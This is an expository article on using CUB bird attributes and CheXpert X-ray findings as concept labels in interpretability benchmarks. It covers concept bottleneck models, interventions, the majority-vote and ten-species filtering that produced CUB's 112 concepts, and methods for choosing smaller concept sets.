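# CUB Bird Attributes and CheXpert X-Ray Findings as Concept Labels: Selection, Balancing and Use in Interpretability Benchmarks

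## Concepts, concept labels and the two datasets

Concept-based interpretability research tries to explain an image model's predictions using concepts, which are properties of an image that a person can name and check, such as a yellow breast on a bird or an enlarged heart on a chest X-ray. Some methods train a model to predict concepts before making any other prediction, while others look for concepts in a model that has already been trained. To test these methods, researchers need images with concept labels, which record whether a concept is present in each image. Two common sources are CUB, a set of bird photographs labeled by paid crowd workers, and CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays labeled by software that reads the radiologists' written reports.

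### Why an explanation needs concept labels

Suppose a model correctly classifies a photograph as an American goldfinch and lists "yellow breast" among the concepts present. It may have recognized the species from the head or wings and raised the "yellow breast" score only because goldfinches in the training photographs usually had one. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor et al., 2026) describes the same failure for a "curved beak" score that tracks cues to the whole species. If the goldfinch has its back to the camera, its breast is not visible and listing "yellow breast" as present is an error, which can be exposed only by a record made independently of the model.

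*CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) includes an X-ray report in which the radiologist noted a diffuse pattern in the lungs and old rib fractures, and ruled out pleural effusion (fluid between the lung and the chest wall). If a model classified this X-ray as abnormal because it wrongly detected an effusion, its explanation would be wrong, but its prediction would still count as correct in a measure of accuracy on "abnormal".

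A concept label can be used to check the value of a concept score, but not whether the score depends on the part of the image that shows the concept. This dependence is called grounding, and testing it requires additional data, such as the marked position of the bird's breast or an edited copy of the photograph.

The data therefore come as triples (x, c, y), where x is the image, c is a list of k concept labels (1 for present, 0 for absent), and y is the target, the final label the model has to predict. For the goldfinch, y is the species and "yellow breast" is one entry of c. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (Chauhan, Tiwari et al., 2022) uses CheXpert in the same form, with y as normal or abnormal and 13 entries in c, including fracture and cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart).

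### Concept bottleneck models

The concept bottleneck model (CBM) uses all three parts of the triple. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived an older idea and gave it the form that later work builds on. One network, g, maps the image to k concept scores. A second, f, maps those scores to the target, so the prediction is

$$\hat{y} = f(g(x)).$$

Since f never receives the image, it can use only the information in the concept scores. In the bird experiments, g was a standard image network with 112 outputs, one per concept, and f was a single linear layer.

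There are three ways to train the pair. Write $L_C$ for the penalty on a wrong concept score and $L_Y$ for the penalty on a wrong target, with i running over images and j over concepts. Independent training fits each part to the recorded labels on its own:

$$\hat{g} = \arg\min_g \sum_{i,j} L_C(g_j(x_i), c_{ij}), \qquad \hat{f} = \arg\min_f \sum_i L_Y(f(c_i), y_i).$$

Sequential training fits g in the same way, then fits f to the scores $\hat{c}_i = \hat{g}(x_i)$ that g actually produces, mistakes included:

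$$\hat{f} = \arg\min_f \sum_i L_Y(f(\hat{c}_i), y_i).$$

Joint training fits both at once, with a number λ that sets how much the concept labels count:

$$\hat{f}, \hat{g} = \arg\min_{f,g} \sum_i \Big[ L_Y(f(g(x_i)), y_i) + \lambda \sum_j L_C(g_j(x_i), c_{ij}) \Big].$$

Koh and colleagues measured a species error on CUB of 24.0% for the independent model, 24.3% for the sequential model and 19.9% for the joint model, against 17.5% for a comparable network trained without concept labels. They note that joint training can change the concepts to suit the target. The joint model's concept error was, if anything, slightly lower than the other two models' (3.1% against 3.4%), so concept error alone does not reveal such a change. This problem is called leakage, which means that information about the target reaches the prediction through concept scores or vectors without being part of the named concepts.

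A CBM differs from an ordinary classifier in that it allows interventions, in which someone replaces a predicted concept with its label to see how the predicted target changes. *Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of crows and ravens, which are both black with black beaks, but ravens are larger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that g outputs 0.95 for black wing, 0.90 for black beak, 0.80 for medium size and 0.20 for large size. Suppose also that f scores each bird by adding the wing and beak scores, then adding twice the "medium" score for crow or twice the "large" score for raven.

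1. Before any correction, crow gets 0.95 + 0.90 + 1.60 = 3.45 and raven gets 0.95 + 0.90 + 0.40 = 2.25. The model predicts crow.
2. A person checks the size and finds that the bird is large.
3. "Medium" goes from 0.80 to 0 and "large" from 0.20 to 1. The wing and beak scores stay as they were.
4. f runs again on the corrected scores. Crow now gets 1.85 and raven 3.85, so the prediction becomes raven.

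One answer settles both size concepts, so they change together, and Koh and colleagues likewise correct bird concepts in whole groups. In their sequential and joint bird models, f takes unbounded raw scores, so there is no obvious value for "present". They use the 95th percentile of the training scores for present and the 5th for absent. The corrections in these experiments come from the dataset's labels, not from a person, so the measured gains are those of an expert who agrees with every label.

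Interventions do not help every model equally. On a second dataset, of knee X-rays graded for arthritis, correcting two of ten concepts cut the typical error from above 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3. The independent model did best once all ten were corrected, as expected, since its f had learned from true labels. A joint model with a very small λ got slightly worse when given the correct concepts.

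### Three related methods

A concept embedding model (CEM) is a CBM with a larger bottleneck. For each concept, it computes two vectors from the image, $\hat{c}^+$ for "present" and $\hat{c}^-$ for "absent", along with a probability p, and passes the mixture $p\,\hat{c}^+ + (1-p)\,\hat{c}^-$ to f. If a concept is present but p = 0.1, an intervention sets p to 1, so f receives only $\hat{c}^+$. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues designed the model for incomplete concept sets, which do not hold enough information to determine the target. One of their tasks has 256 classes but only six yes-or-no concepts, which allow 64 combinations, so no f could separate all the classes from the concepts alone. The vectors can carry the missing information, but this also makes leakage possible.

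A concept activation vector (CAV) needs no special model. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) feed a trained network random images and images with a concept, such as stripes, and record the activations, the numbers inside one layer. They then train a linear classifier to separate the two groups, and the CAV is the direction perpendicular to its boundary. Moving the activations of a zebra photograph slightly along that direction shows whether "stripes" raise or lower the zebra score, and the TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which it rises. Even a random set of images yields a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the training, typically 500 times with fresh random images, and reject concepts whose scores do not differ significantly from one half. Labelled datasets supply the example images. *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial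 Intelligence* (2025), for example, computes its vectors for CUB's 112 concepts.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) start from the other end, with no concept labels. An SAE takes an activation vector a and rewrites it as a longer list of features z, nearly all of them zero, from which it rebuilds the original:

$$z = \sigma(W_{enc}^{\top}(a - b)), \qquad \hat{a} = W_{dec}^{\top} z + b.$$

A sparse autoencoder is trained to reconstruct its input accurately with few active features. Training doesn't link features to words, so someone has to check afterwards whether a feature corresponds to a concept such as "striped belly" or to nothing nameable. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) check this by comparing the images on which a feature is active with the images that human annotators marked as showing a concept. They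 use the concept labels only for this comparison, not for training.

### CUB and CheXpert

CUB, short for Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011, contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Wah, Branson and colleagues collected the photographs from Flickr and had workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, filter and annotate them (*The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*). The vocabulary came from an online tool for identifying birds and has 312 yes-or-no attributes in 28 groups, such as belly colour, which has 15 options. Workers also marked the position of 15 body parts. The dataset's stated uses were telling similar species apart, locating parts and recognising objects through attributes. Bottleneck models came nine years later, and CUB suited them because it has species, attributes and part positions for the same images. Saralajew and colleagues credit this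 combination for CUB's status as the standard benchmark. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, reviewed 123 papers on CBMs published since 2020 and found that 72 of them used CUB. Caltech warns on the dataset's page that the test photographs may overlap with ImageNet, the collection used to pretrain many image networks, including the one Koh and colleagues used for g.

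CheXpert is much larger, with 224,316 chest radiographs of 65,240 patients, taken at Stanford Hospital between 2002 and 2017. Irvin and colleagues chose 14 observations for their frequency in reports and their clinical relevance: 12 pathologies, "Support Devices" (such as tubes and pacemakers) and "No Finding". They released the dataset as a benchmark for detecting these observations. Software had extracted the test labels in the most widely used earlier collection, so scores on it partly measured agreement with that software. CheXpert added a validation set of 200 studies that three radiologists labelled from the images, and a test set of 500 studies labelled by the majority vote of five radiologists. Concept researchers probably value CheXpert most because it saves them the cost of annotation. Skirzyński and colleagues point out that labelling m concepts multiplies that cost by m, and CheXpert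 already has labels for findings that doctors use in their own reasoning. Only 7 of the 123 papers used it, however. Skirzyński and colleagues also caution that neither dataset was built for training on concepts, so it is unclear how noisy the labels are and whether the concepts are sufficient to predict the target.

A CUB label records one worker's judgement of one photograph, with a certainty score of not visible, guessing, probably or definitely. The workers are not bird experts and may call a rufous belly red. CheXpert labels come from software that applies rules to the summary section of the radiologist's report, without access to the X-ray. The software marks a finding positive if the radiologist affirmed it, negative if the radiologist denied it, and uncertain if the radiologist mentioned it without doing either, as with the "atypical infection" offered as one possible reading of the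 lung pattern described earlier. It leaves the label blank if the report does not mention the finding. A blank is weak evidence of absence, since radiologists leave out what they consider unimportant.

The labels collected in both datasets are instance-level, meaning each belongs to one image. Most bottleneck work on CUB replaces them with class-level labels, which all images of a species share. Koh and colleagues made these by majority vote, so if more than half of the crow photographs are marked "black wing", every crow photograph gets that label.

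### Scoring concept predictions

The usual metrics all compare a model's concept scores with the concept labels. The table gives invented scores for one concept, "yellow breast", on ten photographs. A score above 0.5 counts as a prediction that the concept is present, which is the convention in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) and elsewhere.

| Photograph | Score | Prediction | Label | Outcome |
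|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92 | present | present | true positive |
| B | 0.81 | present | absent | false positive |
| C | 0.67 | present | present | true positive |
| D | 0.45 | absent | present | false negative |
| E | 0.38 | absent | absent | true negative |
| F | 0.30 | absent | present | false negative |
| G | 0.22 | absent | absent | true negative |
| H | 0.15 | absent | absent | true negative |
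| I | 0.09 | absent | absent | true negative |
| J | 0.04 | absent | absent | true negative |

Prevalence, the share of images in which the concept is labelled present, is 4/10. With TP, FP, FN and TN for the counts of the four outcomes (2, 1, 2 and 5):

- Concept accuracy is the share of correct predictions, (TP + TN)/10 = 0.70.
- Precision is the share of "present" predictions that are right, TP/(TP + FP) = 2/3, or 0.67.
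- Recall is the share of present concepts that the model finds, TP/(TP + FN) = 2/4, or 0.50.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN) = 4/7, or 0.57.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on the 0.5 threshold. The curve plots recall against the share of absent cases wrongly marked present as the threshold falls. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen "present" image scores higher than a randomly chosen "absent" one. The table has 4 × 6 = 24 such pairs. A scores higher than all six absent images, C and D each score higher than five, and F scores higher than four, so AUROC is 20/24, or 0.83. A model that ranked images at random would get about 0.5.

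With many concepts, researchers usually compute a score for each and take the average. The choice of score can change how large a difference looks. When Koh and colleagues used linear classifiers to predict the bird concepts from an ordinary network, much as one does for a CAV, average accuracy was 91%, against 97% for the bottleneck models, and F1 was 0.77 against 0.92. Accuracy gives credit for every correct "absent", and the rarer a concept is, the more of those there are.

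### From annotations to a benchmark

Anyone who builds a benchmark from these annotations has to make four choices, and published work makes them differently.

Papers that use these datasets differ in which concepts they keep. Koh and colleagues cut CUB's 312 attributes to 112 by dropping those present in too few species, and *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) randomly selects 22 of those 112 to create a deliberately incomplete set. On CheXpert, Chauhan and colleagues use 13 concepts and *Graph Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses 11.

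Researchers must also choose which labels to trust. Bird labels can come from a single worker or from the majority for the species, and X-ray labels can come from software or from radiologists. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) instead extracts ten concepts of its own from the CheXpert reports by matching text patterns.

A third choice is whether to keep a dataset's label proportions or even them out. In CheXpert's training set, 56.4% of studies are marked positive for support devices but only 1.3% for "Pleural Other". *Beyond Explanation* uses a test set of 1,000 X-rays balanced over five findings.

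Chauhan and colleagues report accuracy for CUB and AUROC for CheXpert, which are not directly comparable. On the balanced set in *Beyond Explanation*, the same X-ray classifier scores 53.7% in accuracy and 82.1% in AUROC.

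## How 312 bird attributes became 112 concepts

Bottleneck models trained on CUB usually take a photograph's "yellow breast" label from a vote over many photographs of the same species. A second rule removes every attribute that wins the vote in fewer than ten species. Koh and colleagues applied both steps in 2020, and most later work on CUB starts from the resulting 112 concepts.

### What the workers recorded

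The identification tool from which Wah and colleagues took the attributes is the website whatbird.com. Most of the attributes describe the colour, pattern or shape of one body part. Workers answered 28 questions about each photograph, one per attribute group, and each answer fills in a whole group. A choice of belly colour, for example, settles 15 labels. Over 11,788 photographs, that makes about 330,000 answers and 3.7 million yes-or-no labels. (The README file that Wah and colleagues supply with the data gives the number of attributes as 322, apparently a slip.)

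Several workers checked each photograph before it entered the dataset. Five workers marked the position of each body part, and the dataset records the median of their clicks. The technical report does not give the number of workers who labeled each attribute, but Koh and colleagues and Saralajew and colleagues report that it was one. With only one answer per attribute for each photograph, nobody can measure how often workers would agree about the same bird.

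The certainty scores are 1 (not visible), 2 (guessing), 3 (probably) and 4 (definitely). A score of 1 means the part can't be seen in the photograph, while the other scores record the worker's confidence. PyTorch Concepts' *Source code for torch_concepts.data.datasets.cub*, part of a software library for concept-based models, has a setting that turns the scores into probabilities. "Not visible" and "guessing" both become 0.5, "probably" becomes 0.75 and "definitely" becomes 1. The program then draws each label at random with that probability. A comment in the code says the probability should be flipped for an absent concept, but the default table has the same values for present and absent. With that table, a concept labelled "definitely absent" is always drawn as present. The setting is off by default, and the usual labels are zeros and ones with no certainty attached.

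### The vote and the filter

The reduction has four steps, in which $a_{ij}$ is the worker's label of attribute j on image i (1 for present, 0 for absent) and $n_s$ is the number of voting images of species s.

1. For each species and attribute, find the share of images that the workers marked "present".
2. Set the species' label to present if that share is more than half:

$$v_{sj} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \frac{1}{n_s}\sum_{i \in s} a_{ij} > \frac{1}{2} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

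3. Give that label to every image of the species, whatever its own worker recorded.
4. Keep attribute j only if it is present in at least ten species:

$$\sum_{s=1}^{200} v_{sj} \geq 10.$$

Most CUB species have 60 photographs. Suppose all 60 are counted in a species' majority vote, and workers marked "black wing" in 33 of them and "white belly" in 27. Black wing has a share of 55%, so all 60 photographs are labeled with it, including the 27 where workers did not mark it. White belly has a share of only 45%, so it is removed from the 27 photographs where workers marked it. Across the dataset, Saralajew and colleagues find that class-level and instance-level labels differ for about 18% of image–concept pairs.

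The majority vote probably uses fewer than 60 photographs per species, because Koh and colleagues describe the shared labels as an assumption about the birds in the training data. CUB's official training set has 5,994 photographs, about 30 per species, and they set a fifth of it aside for validation. Chauhan and colleagues use a similar split, which leaves 4,796 training photographs, or about 24 per species. If the vote uses 24 photographs drawn at random from the 60, "black wing" has about a 36% chance of not getting a majority, including a 17% chance of an exact tie. The test photographs are not counted in such a vote, but they are still given the labels it produces.

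### Ties and hidden parts

Descriptions of the procedure differ on ties. Koh and colleagues require "more than 50%" for an attribute to count as present, so read literally, a 12–12 tie counts as absent. *Neuro-symbolic Rule Learning in Real-world Classification Tasks* (2023) describes the same procedure as taking the median label of each species. The median equals the majority when the number of yes-or-no labels is odd, but the median of 12 ones and 12 zeros is 0.5, which is neither present nor absent, so a program needs another rule for ties.

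Hidden parts matter more, since tails, legs and bellies are often out of view. Suppose the tail is hidden in 20 of 60 photographs, and workers marked "notched tail" in 24 of the other 40. If hidden tails count as votes for "absent", the share is 24/60, or 40%, and the species is labeled as having no notched tail. If they are left out of the vote, the share is 24/40, or 60%, and all 60 photographs are labeled "notched tail", including the 20 where the tail is hidden. Koh and colleagues write that they use the visibility information for interventions and not for training, but they don't specify which voting rule they used. The loaders in PyTorch Concepts don't show the rule either, because they read the finished labels and contain no voting step. Anyone whose result depends on the rule would have to rerun the vote on the original labels both ways and compare the outcomes with the published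 files.

Under either rule, some photographs are labeled with concepts that nobody can see in them. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) is a user study that showed people a model's concept predictions for two species of sparrow. Because of this problem, the study kept only test photographs that clearly showed every relevant body region, so that participants could check the predictions.

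Hidden parts cause a second problem during interventions. According to the appendix of Koh and colleagues' paper, the corrected value of a concept that is not visible is always 0, even where the species' label is 1. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) tested this practice on photographs for which the model had already predicted every concept correctly. Replacing those predictions with correct labels should not have changed the species error, but the error kept rising as more concepts were replaced, to more than seven times its starting value. The paper's example is a black tern whose wings are out of view. The 0-or-1 format has no value for missing information, so the hidden wings are recorded as not black, while every black tern in the species classifier's training data had black wings.

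### Males, females and young birds

The vote relies on birds of one species looking alike. Koh and colleagues consider this mostly true of CUB, with exceptions for occlusion and differences in sex and age. In those cases, the vote can remove correct labels as easily as wrong ones. For example, suppose a species had black-winged males and brown-winged females, with 36 photographs of males and 24 of females. Black wings would win with 60% of the vote, and all 24 females would be labelled as having black wings, even if every worker had answered correctly.

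A third plumage can leave the species with no wing colour label. If 24 photographs show black-winged males, 18 show brown-winged females and 18 show grey-winged young birds, the shares are 40%, 30% and 30%. Each colour is a separate yes-or-no vote that needs more than half, so all three fail.

*A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* describes a real case of this kind. Most photographs of the black tern in CUB show black underparts, but a minority show white ones. The vote labels all of them black, so the species classifier is trained only on black terns with black underparts. It can then get the species wrong when the model correctly predicts white underparts for one of the minority birds, but gets it right when the model wrongly predicts black. An intervention reduces the error for these birds only if it changes the concept from white to black, which is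 false. Since the replacement labels also come from the vote, a benchmark counts that change as a successful correction.

### The ten-species threshold

An attribute is kept only if it wins the vote in at least ten species. With about 60 photographs per species, ten species make up about 600 of the 11,788 images, so every concept in the final dataset is present in at least roughly 5% of images. The average is higher. Koh and colleagues report about one "present" label for every nine "absent" ones, an imbalance they offset with weights in the training loss.

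This floor applies to prevalence after the vote, which can differ greatly from the share of photographs that workers marked. An attribute marked in 40% of the photographs of every species would fail the majority vote in every species and be deleted. If workers instead marked an attribute in 31 of 60 photographs in each of ten species, and nowhere else, its raw prevalence would be only 2.6%. The vote would raise that to 5.1%, and the attribute would be kept.

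The two thresholds can also combine so that one worker's answer decides whether a concept exists. Suppose an attribute counts as present in exactly ten species, one of them by a vote of 13 to 11. If one of the 13 workers had answered differently, that vote would have been a tie. If ties count as absent, the attribute would then be present in only nine species and would be dropped from the labels of all 11,788 images.

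Koh and colleagues explain why very rare attributes are a problem, but not why they set the threshold at ten species. *Neuro-symbolic Rule Learning in Real-world Classification Tasks* treats the threshold as a setting the researcher chooses. It keeps 112 attributes for all 200 species in the dataset and 34 for the first three species, where no attribute could meet a threshold of ten.

### The concepts that survive

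PyTorch Concepts includes the names of all 312 attributes and the positions of the 112 that Koh and colleagues kept. Matching the positions to the names identifies those 112. Numbering starts at zero, so position 1 is the second attribute, a dagger-shaped bill.

| Attribute groups | Options in each | Concepts kept in each |
|---|---|---|
| Colour of wing, upperparts, underparts, back, breast, nape, belly; primary colour | 15 | brown, grey, yellow, black, white, buff |
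| Colour of forehead, crown | 15 | blue, brown, grey, yellow, black, white |
| Colour of upper tail, under tail | 15 | brown, grey, black, white, buff |
| Throat colour | 15 | grey, yellow, black, white, buff |
| Colour of leg, bill | 15 | grey, black, buff |
| Eye colour | 14 | black |
| Bill shape | 9 | dagger, hooked (seabird), all-purpose, cone |
| Bill length | 3 | same as head, shorter than head |
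| Head pattern | 11 | eyebrow, plain |
| Tail shape | 6 | notched |
| Wing shape | 5 | rounded, pointed |
| Size | 5 | very small, small, medium |
| Body shape | 14 | duck-like, perching |
| Pattern of breast, back, tail | 4 | solid, striped, multi-coloured |
| Belly pattern | 4 | solid |
| Wing pattern | 4 | solid, spotted, striped, multi-coloured |

All 28 attribute groups remain, though three have only one concept each. Colours make up 82 of the 112 concepts, and black is the only colour kept for every part. Eight colours no longer appear for any part: iridescent, purple, rufous, olive, green, pink, orange and red. Blue remains only for the forehead and crown.

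The gaps limit what a person can tell a model during an intervention. A correction covers a whole group, so someone who answers "red" for the wing colour can only set the six remaining wing colours to absent. Answering "green" has the same effect, so the species classifier cannot tell the two answers apart. The earlier example of crows and ravens needs a concept for "large", but the list no longer includes sizes above medium. A person could correct the raven's size only by switching "medium" off.

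The mix of birds in the dataset also affects which attributes reach ten species. CUB has 21 species with "sparrow" in their name and 25 with "warbler", so features common in either group pass easily. It has only four hummingbirds, counting the green violetear, so the "hummingbird-like" body shape would have had little chance of reaching ten species even if every worker had chosen it for all four.

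### Reasons for the rule, and its cost

The best argument for voting is that individual labels are noisy. Some workers, for example, call rufous (reddish-brown) bellies red. If each worker has a 20% chance of getting a given label wrong, independently of the others, the chance that at least 12 of 24 workers are wrong is only about one in a thousand. But this calculation holds only if the errors are independent. If most people who see a rufous belly call it red, the majority label will be wrong too, and adding more photographs will only make it look more certain. Voting also can't distinguish an error from a real difference between two birds, as the black tern shows.

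Voting also makes species easier to predict. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* compared models with and without voting on CUB and found that voting greatly lowered species error during interventions. On the paper's artificial datasets, errors rose both before and after interventions as concept values varied more within a class. Lower species error doesn't establish that the labels describe the photographs better, because a label shared by all images of a species will help to predict the species even when it is wrong for a particular image.

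The argument for the ten-species filter is that a network cannot learn a concept from a handful of examples. An attribute present in two species would have about 48 positive training photographs out of 4,796. Koh and colleagues' most direct evidence comes from their other dataset, the knee X-rays, where very sparse findings were hard to predict and including them made the predicted arthritis grade less accurate. They removed every finding absent in at least 95% of the training data, which left 10 of 18. The bird filter has nearly the same 5% floor, but they report no comparable test of it on CUB. The knee result may not carry over to birds, because a rare finding in a knee may occur at any grade of arthritis, whereas a bird attribute that is rare after the vote belongs, by construction, to a few particular species.

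An attribute that occurs in few species can be very informative when it is present. If it occurs in only nine of the 200 species, seeing it narrows the candidates to nine, whereas an attribute that occurs in 100 species leaves 100. The rarer attribute is less useful on average because it is absent for the other 191 species, and a filter meant to keep concepts that are often informative would also tend to remove it. But people often recognise a bird by such a feature. For example, CUB includes the red-winged blackbird, but "red wing" is not one of the 112 concepts.

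The remaining labels are still enough to identify the species. Saralajew and colleagues note that each species has its own combination of the 112, and *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* reduced the species error to 0% by replacing every predicted concept with its label. The missing labels therefore limit how a model can explain its answer. It can still learn to recognise the red-winged blackbird, but it has to justify the answer without the feature a birdwatcher would name first.

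### How the 112 became the default

Few researchers need to do the reduction themselves, because Koh and colleagues released its output as well as their code. The instructions in one PyTorch Concepts loader recommend downloading the preprocessed data as the simplest way to get CUB, and give running the preprocessing as the second option. Another loader in the library downloads the files automatically from the repository for *Concept Embedding Models*, because the library's programmers could not find them in the original repository. The folder is called "class_attr_data_10", presumably after the ten-species threshold. Each entry still contains a file path from the computer cluster where the files were made, so the loader has to rewrite the path to find the photograph.

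Other researchers reimplement the procedure from its description. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* applies the same vote and threshold, citing earlier papers as precedent, although it documents the harm to minority birds. Saralajew and colleagues write that evaluations of bottleneck models use the processed version in practice.

Papers that report concept accuracy on the 112 concepts can be compared directly because they use the same labels, but they also share any mistakes in those labels. If the vote gave a species the wrong wing colour, every model trained on the files learned that colour, and every test on them counted it as correct, so agreement among many papers is no evidence that the label is right. The workers' original answers are still in Caltech's release, so a researcher who wants to restore red wings can lower the threshold and run the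 vote again, though the new scores will not be directly comparable with published ones.

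## Choosing smaller sets of bird attributes

Most papers on CUB use the standard 112 concepts, but some experiments have used only 50, 22, seven or six, and SUB, a benchmark of edited bird images, uses 45. Some researchers want an incomplete concept set so that they can test how a model performs when information is missing. Others want a list short enough for a person to read and correct, or one suited to a narrower prediction target than the 200 species. Their selection rules favour very different concepts.

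### How many concepts people can use

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) made an early argument for short concept lists in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*. Explanation methods at the time used hundreds or even thousands of concepts. In the paper's human studies, explanations became much less useful in practice beyond 32 concepts. The standard bird set has 112 attributes.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also found that concepts are often harder for a network to learn than the classes they supposedly explain. Suppose a network recognises a species in 95% of its photographs but detects the bird's white throat in only 70%. In at least 25% of the photographs, it recognised the species without detecting the throat. The researchers concluded that explanations should use only visually salient concepts.

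Later work has used short lists without retesting the limit. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* cites the 2023 paper as a reason to show people only six concepts. In *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) built a single model that can predict the species from the first 8, 16, 24, 32 or 64 concepts of a ranked list, or from all 112. It identified 71.8% of test birds with 32 concepts and 73.2% with all 112, so shortening the list can reduce accuracy only slightly if the right concepts are kept.

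### Removing whole groups

CUB-Incomplete keeps 22 of the 112 concepts, which make up seven of the 28 attribute groups. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues devised this subset in 2023, and *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) still uses it to test how models handle missing information.

Removing concepts one at a time would leave clues to the missing ones. If "brown" were removed from the wing colours, a bird with none of the other five colours would probably have brown wings. Removing the whole group takes these clues away.

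Some information remains because the groups overlap. Marcou and colleagues give breast colour and underparts colour as an example of closely related attributes, and losing one matters little if the other is kept. The groups also differ in size, so seven of them can hold from 11 to 42 of the 112 concepts, with an average of 28. This rule does not prioritise important or visible attributes, and the difficulty of the benchmark depends on which groups happen to remain.

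### Ranking by relevance minus redundancy

Chen and colleagues rank the 112 concepts before training, using a criterion called mRMR (maximum relevance, minimum redundancy). Let $S_{t-1}$ be the set of concepts already chosen. The next concept is

$$c_t = \arg\max_{c_i \notin S_{t-1}} \Big[ I(c_i; y) - \frac{1}{|S_{t-1}|} \sum_{c_j \in S_{t-1}} I(c_i; c_j) \Big].$$

Here, I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The first term is the concept's relevance to the species y. The second is its redundancy, or average overlap with the concepts already on the list. After choosing "red breast", for example, the procedure should skip "red chest" and choose a concept such as beak shape.

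The table below lists the first eight concepts. The second column gives their names in the paper, and the third gives the concepts those names probably stand for.

| Rank | Name in the paper | Probable concept | Relevance | Redundancy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | perching-like shape | solid back | 0.6931 | 0.0000 | 0.6931 |
| 2 | orange bill | black bill | 0.6930 | 0.0046 | 0.6884 |
| 3 | black underparts | white underparts | 0.6830 | 0.0061 | 0.6769 |
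| 4 | orange upperparts | black upperparts | 0.6760 | 0.0035 | 0.6726 |
| 5 | buff belly | rounded wings | 0.6823 | 0.0084 | 0.6739 |
| 6 | spatulate bill | all-purpose bill | 0.6762 | 0.0146 | 0.6615 |
| 7 | multi-coloured back | solid tail | 0.6830 | 0.0249 | 0.6580 |
| 8 | large size | small size | 0.6577 | 0.0144 | 0.6433 |

The paper's attribute names are almost certainly off by one place. They include orange, red and rufous, which the ten-species rule had removed for every body part. In CUB's list, the four bill shapes in the ranking (curved, needle, spatulate and all-purpose) each come directly before one that Koh and colleagues kept (dagger, hooked seabird, all-purpose and cone, respectively). The likely cause is that the positions of the 112 concepts are numbered from zero, while CUB's list is numbered from one. The error affects only the names, not the ranking or the model's accuracy.

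The relevance values also show what the rule favours. When all birds of a species share one label, the species fully determines the concept, and relevance depends only on the concept's prevalence p:

$$I(c; y) = -p \ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p).$$

This is highest at p = 1/2, where it equals ln 2 (0.6931), the top value in the table. A concept present in only ten of the 200 species gets about 0.199. The rule therefore favours concepts that split the species evenly, even if they are hard to see. A blue forehead, which few species have, comes 105th once the names are corrected. Black eyes come last because almost every species has them.

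Redundancy has little effect on the order because it never exceeds 0.071, while relevance ranges from 0.159 to 0.693. The formula averages a concept's overlap with those already chosen, so the penalty for duplicating one of them shrinks as the list grows. At the 18th choice, an exact copy of one earlier concept would lose a seventeenth of its relevance if it had no overlap with the other 16. With the names corrected, the first 18 concepts include white underparts, white belly, white throat and white breast.

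The ranking still works well for predicting species from few concepts. The model identified 40.9% of birds from eight concepts and 63.2% from 16. With eight concepts, its F1 averaged over species was about 34%, compared with about 3% for a model that used a random order. The two models had about the same F1 with all 112 concepts.

### Following a model's output

*DiConStruct* (Moreira, Bono and colleagues, 2024) selected concepts to explain one network, which separates warblers from other birds. It first reduced each of the 28 attribute groups to a yes-or-no concept for whether the bird has the group's most common value. It then kept the seven concepts that best tracked the network's warbler score, measured by AUROC.

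| Concept | All birds (%) | Warblers (%) | Other birds (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perching-like shape | 48.68 | 76.85 | 44.60 |
| Bill shorter than head | 56.11 | 75.44 | 53.31 |
| All-purpose bill | 39.18 | 73.22 | 34.25 |
| Black eye | 83.75 | 91.54 | 82.62 |
| Black nape | 26.48 | 18.86 | 27.58 |
| Mainly black | 35.54 | 28.52 | 36.56 |
| Black back | 28.60 | 23.02 | 29.40 |

Only the first three attributes differ much between warblers and other birds; the gap for the other four is less than ten percentage points. The first step probably removed better candidates, since it would keep "yellow breast" only if yellow were the most common breast colour in the whole dataset.

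This rule favours concepts that correlate with the network's answers, including any shortcut the network has learned. That suits an explanation of the network, but it also inflates the result, because Moreira and colleagues then measure how closely their explainer reproduces the same score. The competing methods in the paper use the same seven concepts, so the selection probably affects the level of the results more than the ranking of the methods. Concept accuracy was about 75% for all of them, compared with 66% for always guessing the more common value.

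### Picking what people can see

In the sparrow study, participants had to tell Le Conte's sparrow from the Savannah sparrow. The researchers started with the concepts whose labels differ between the two species and dropped those open to interpretation, such as the bird's main colour. They kept six: buff breast, buff nape and solid belly for Le Conte's sparrow, and striped breast, white throat and brown crown for the Savannah sparrow.

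Since each species has a single label for each concept, any one of the six concepts is enough to separate the two species. Under mRMR, the second concept would score about zero because it repeats the first exactly. The repetition can still help people, since someone who can't see the crown clearly may be able to check the throat.

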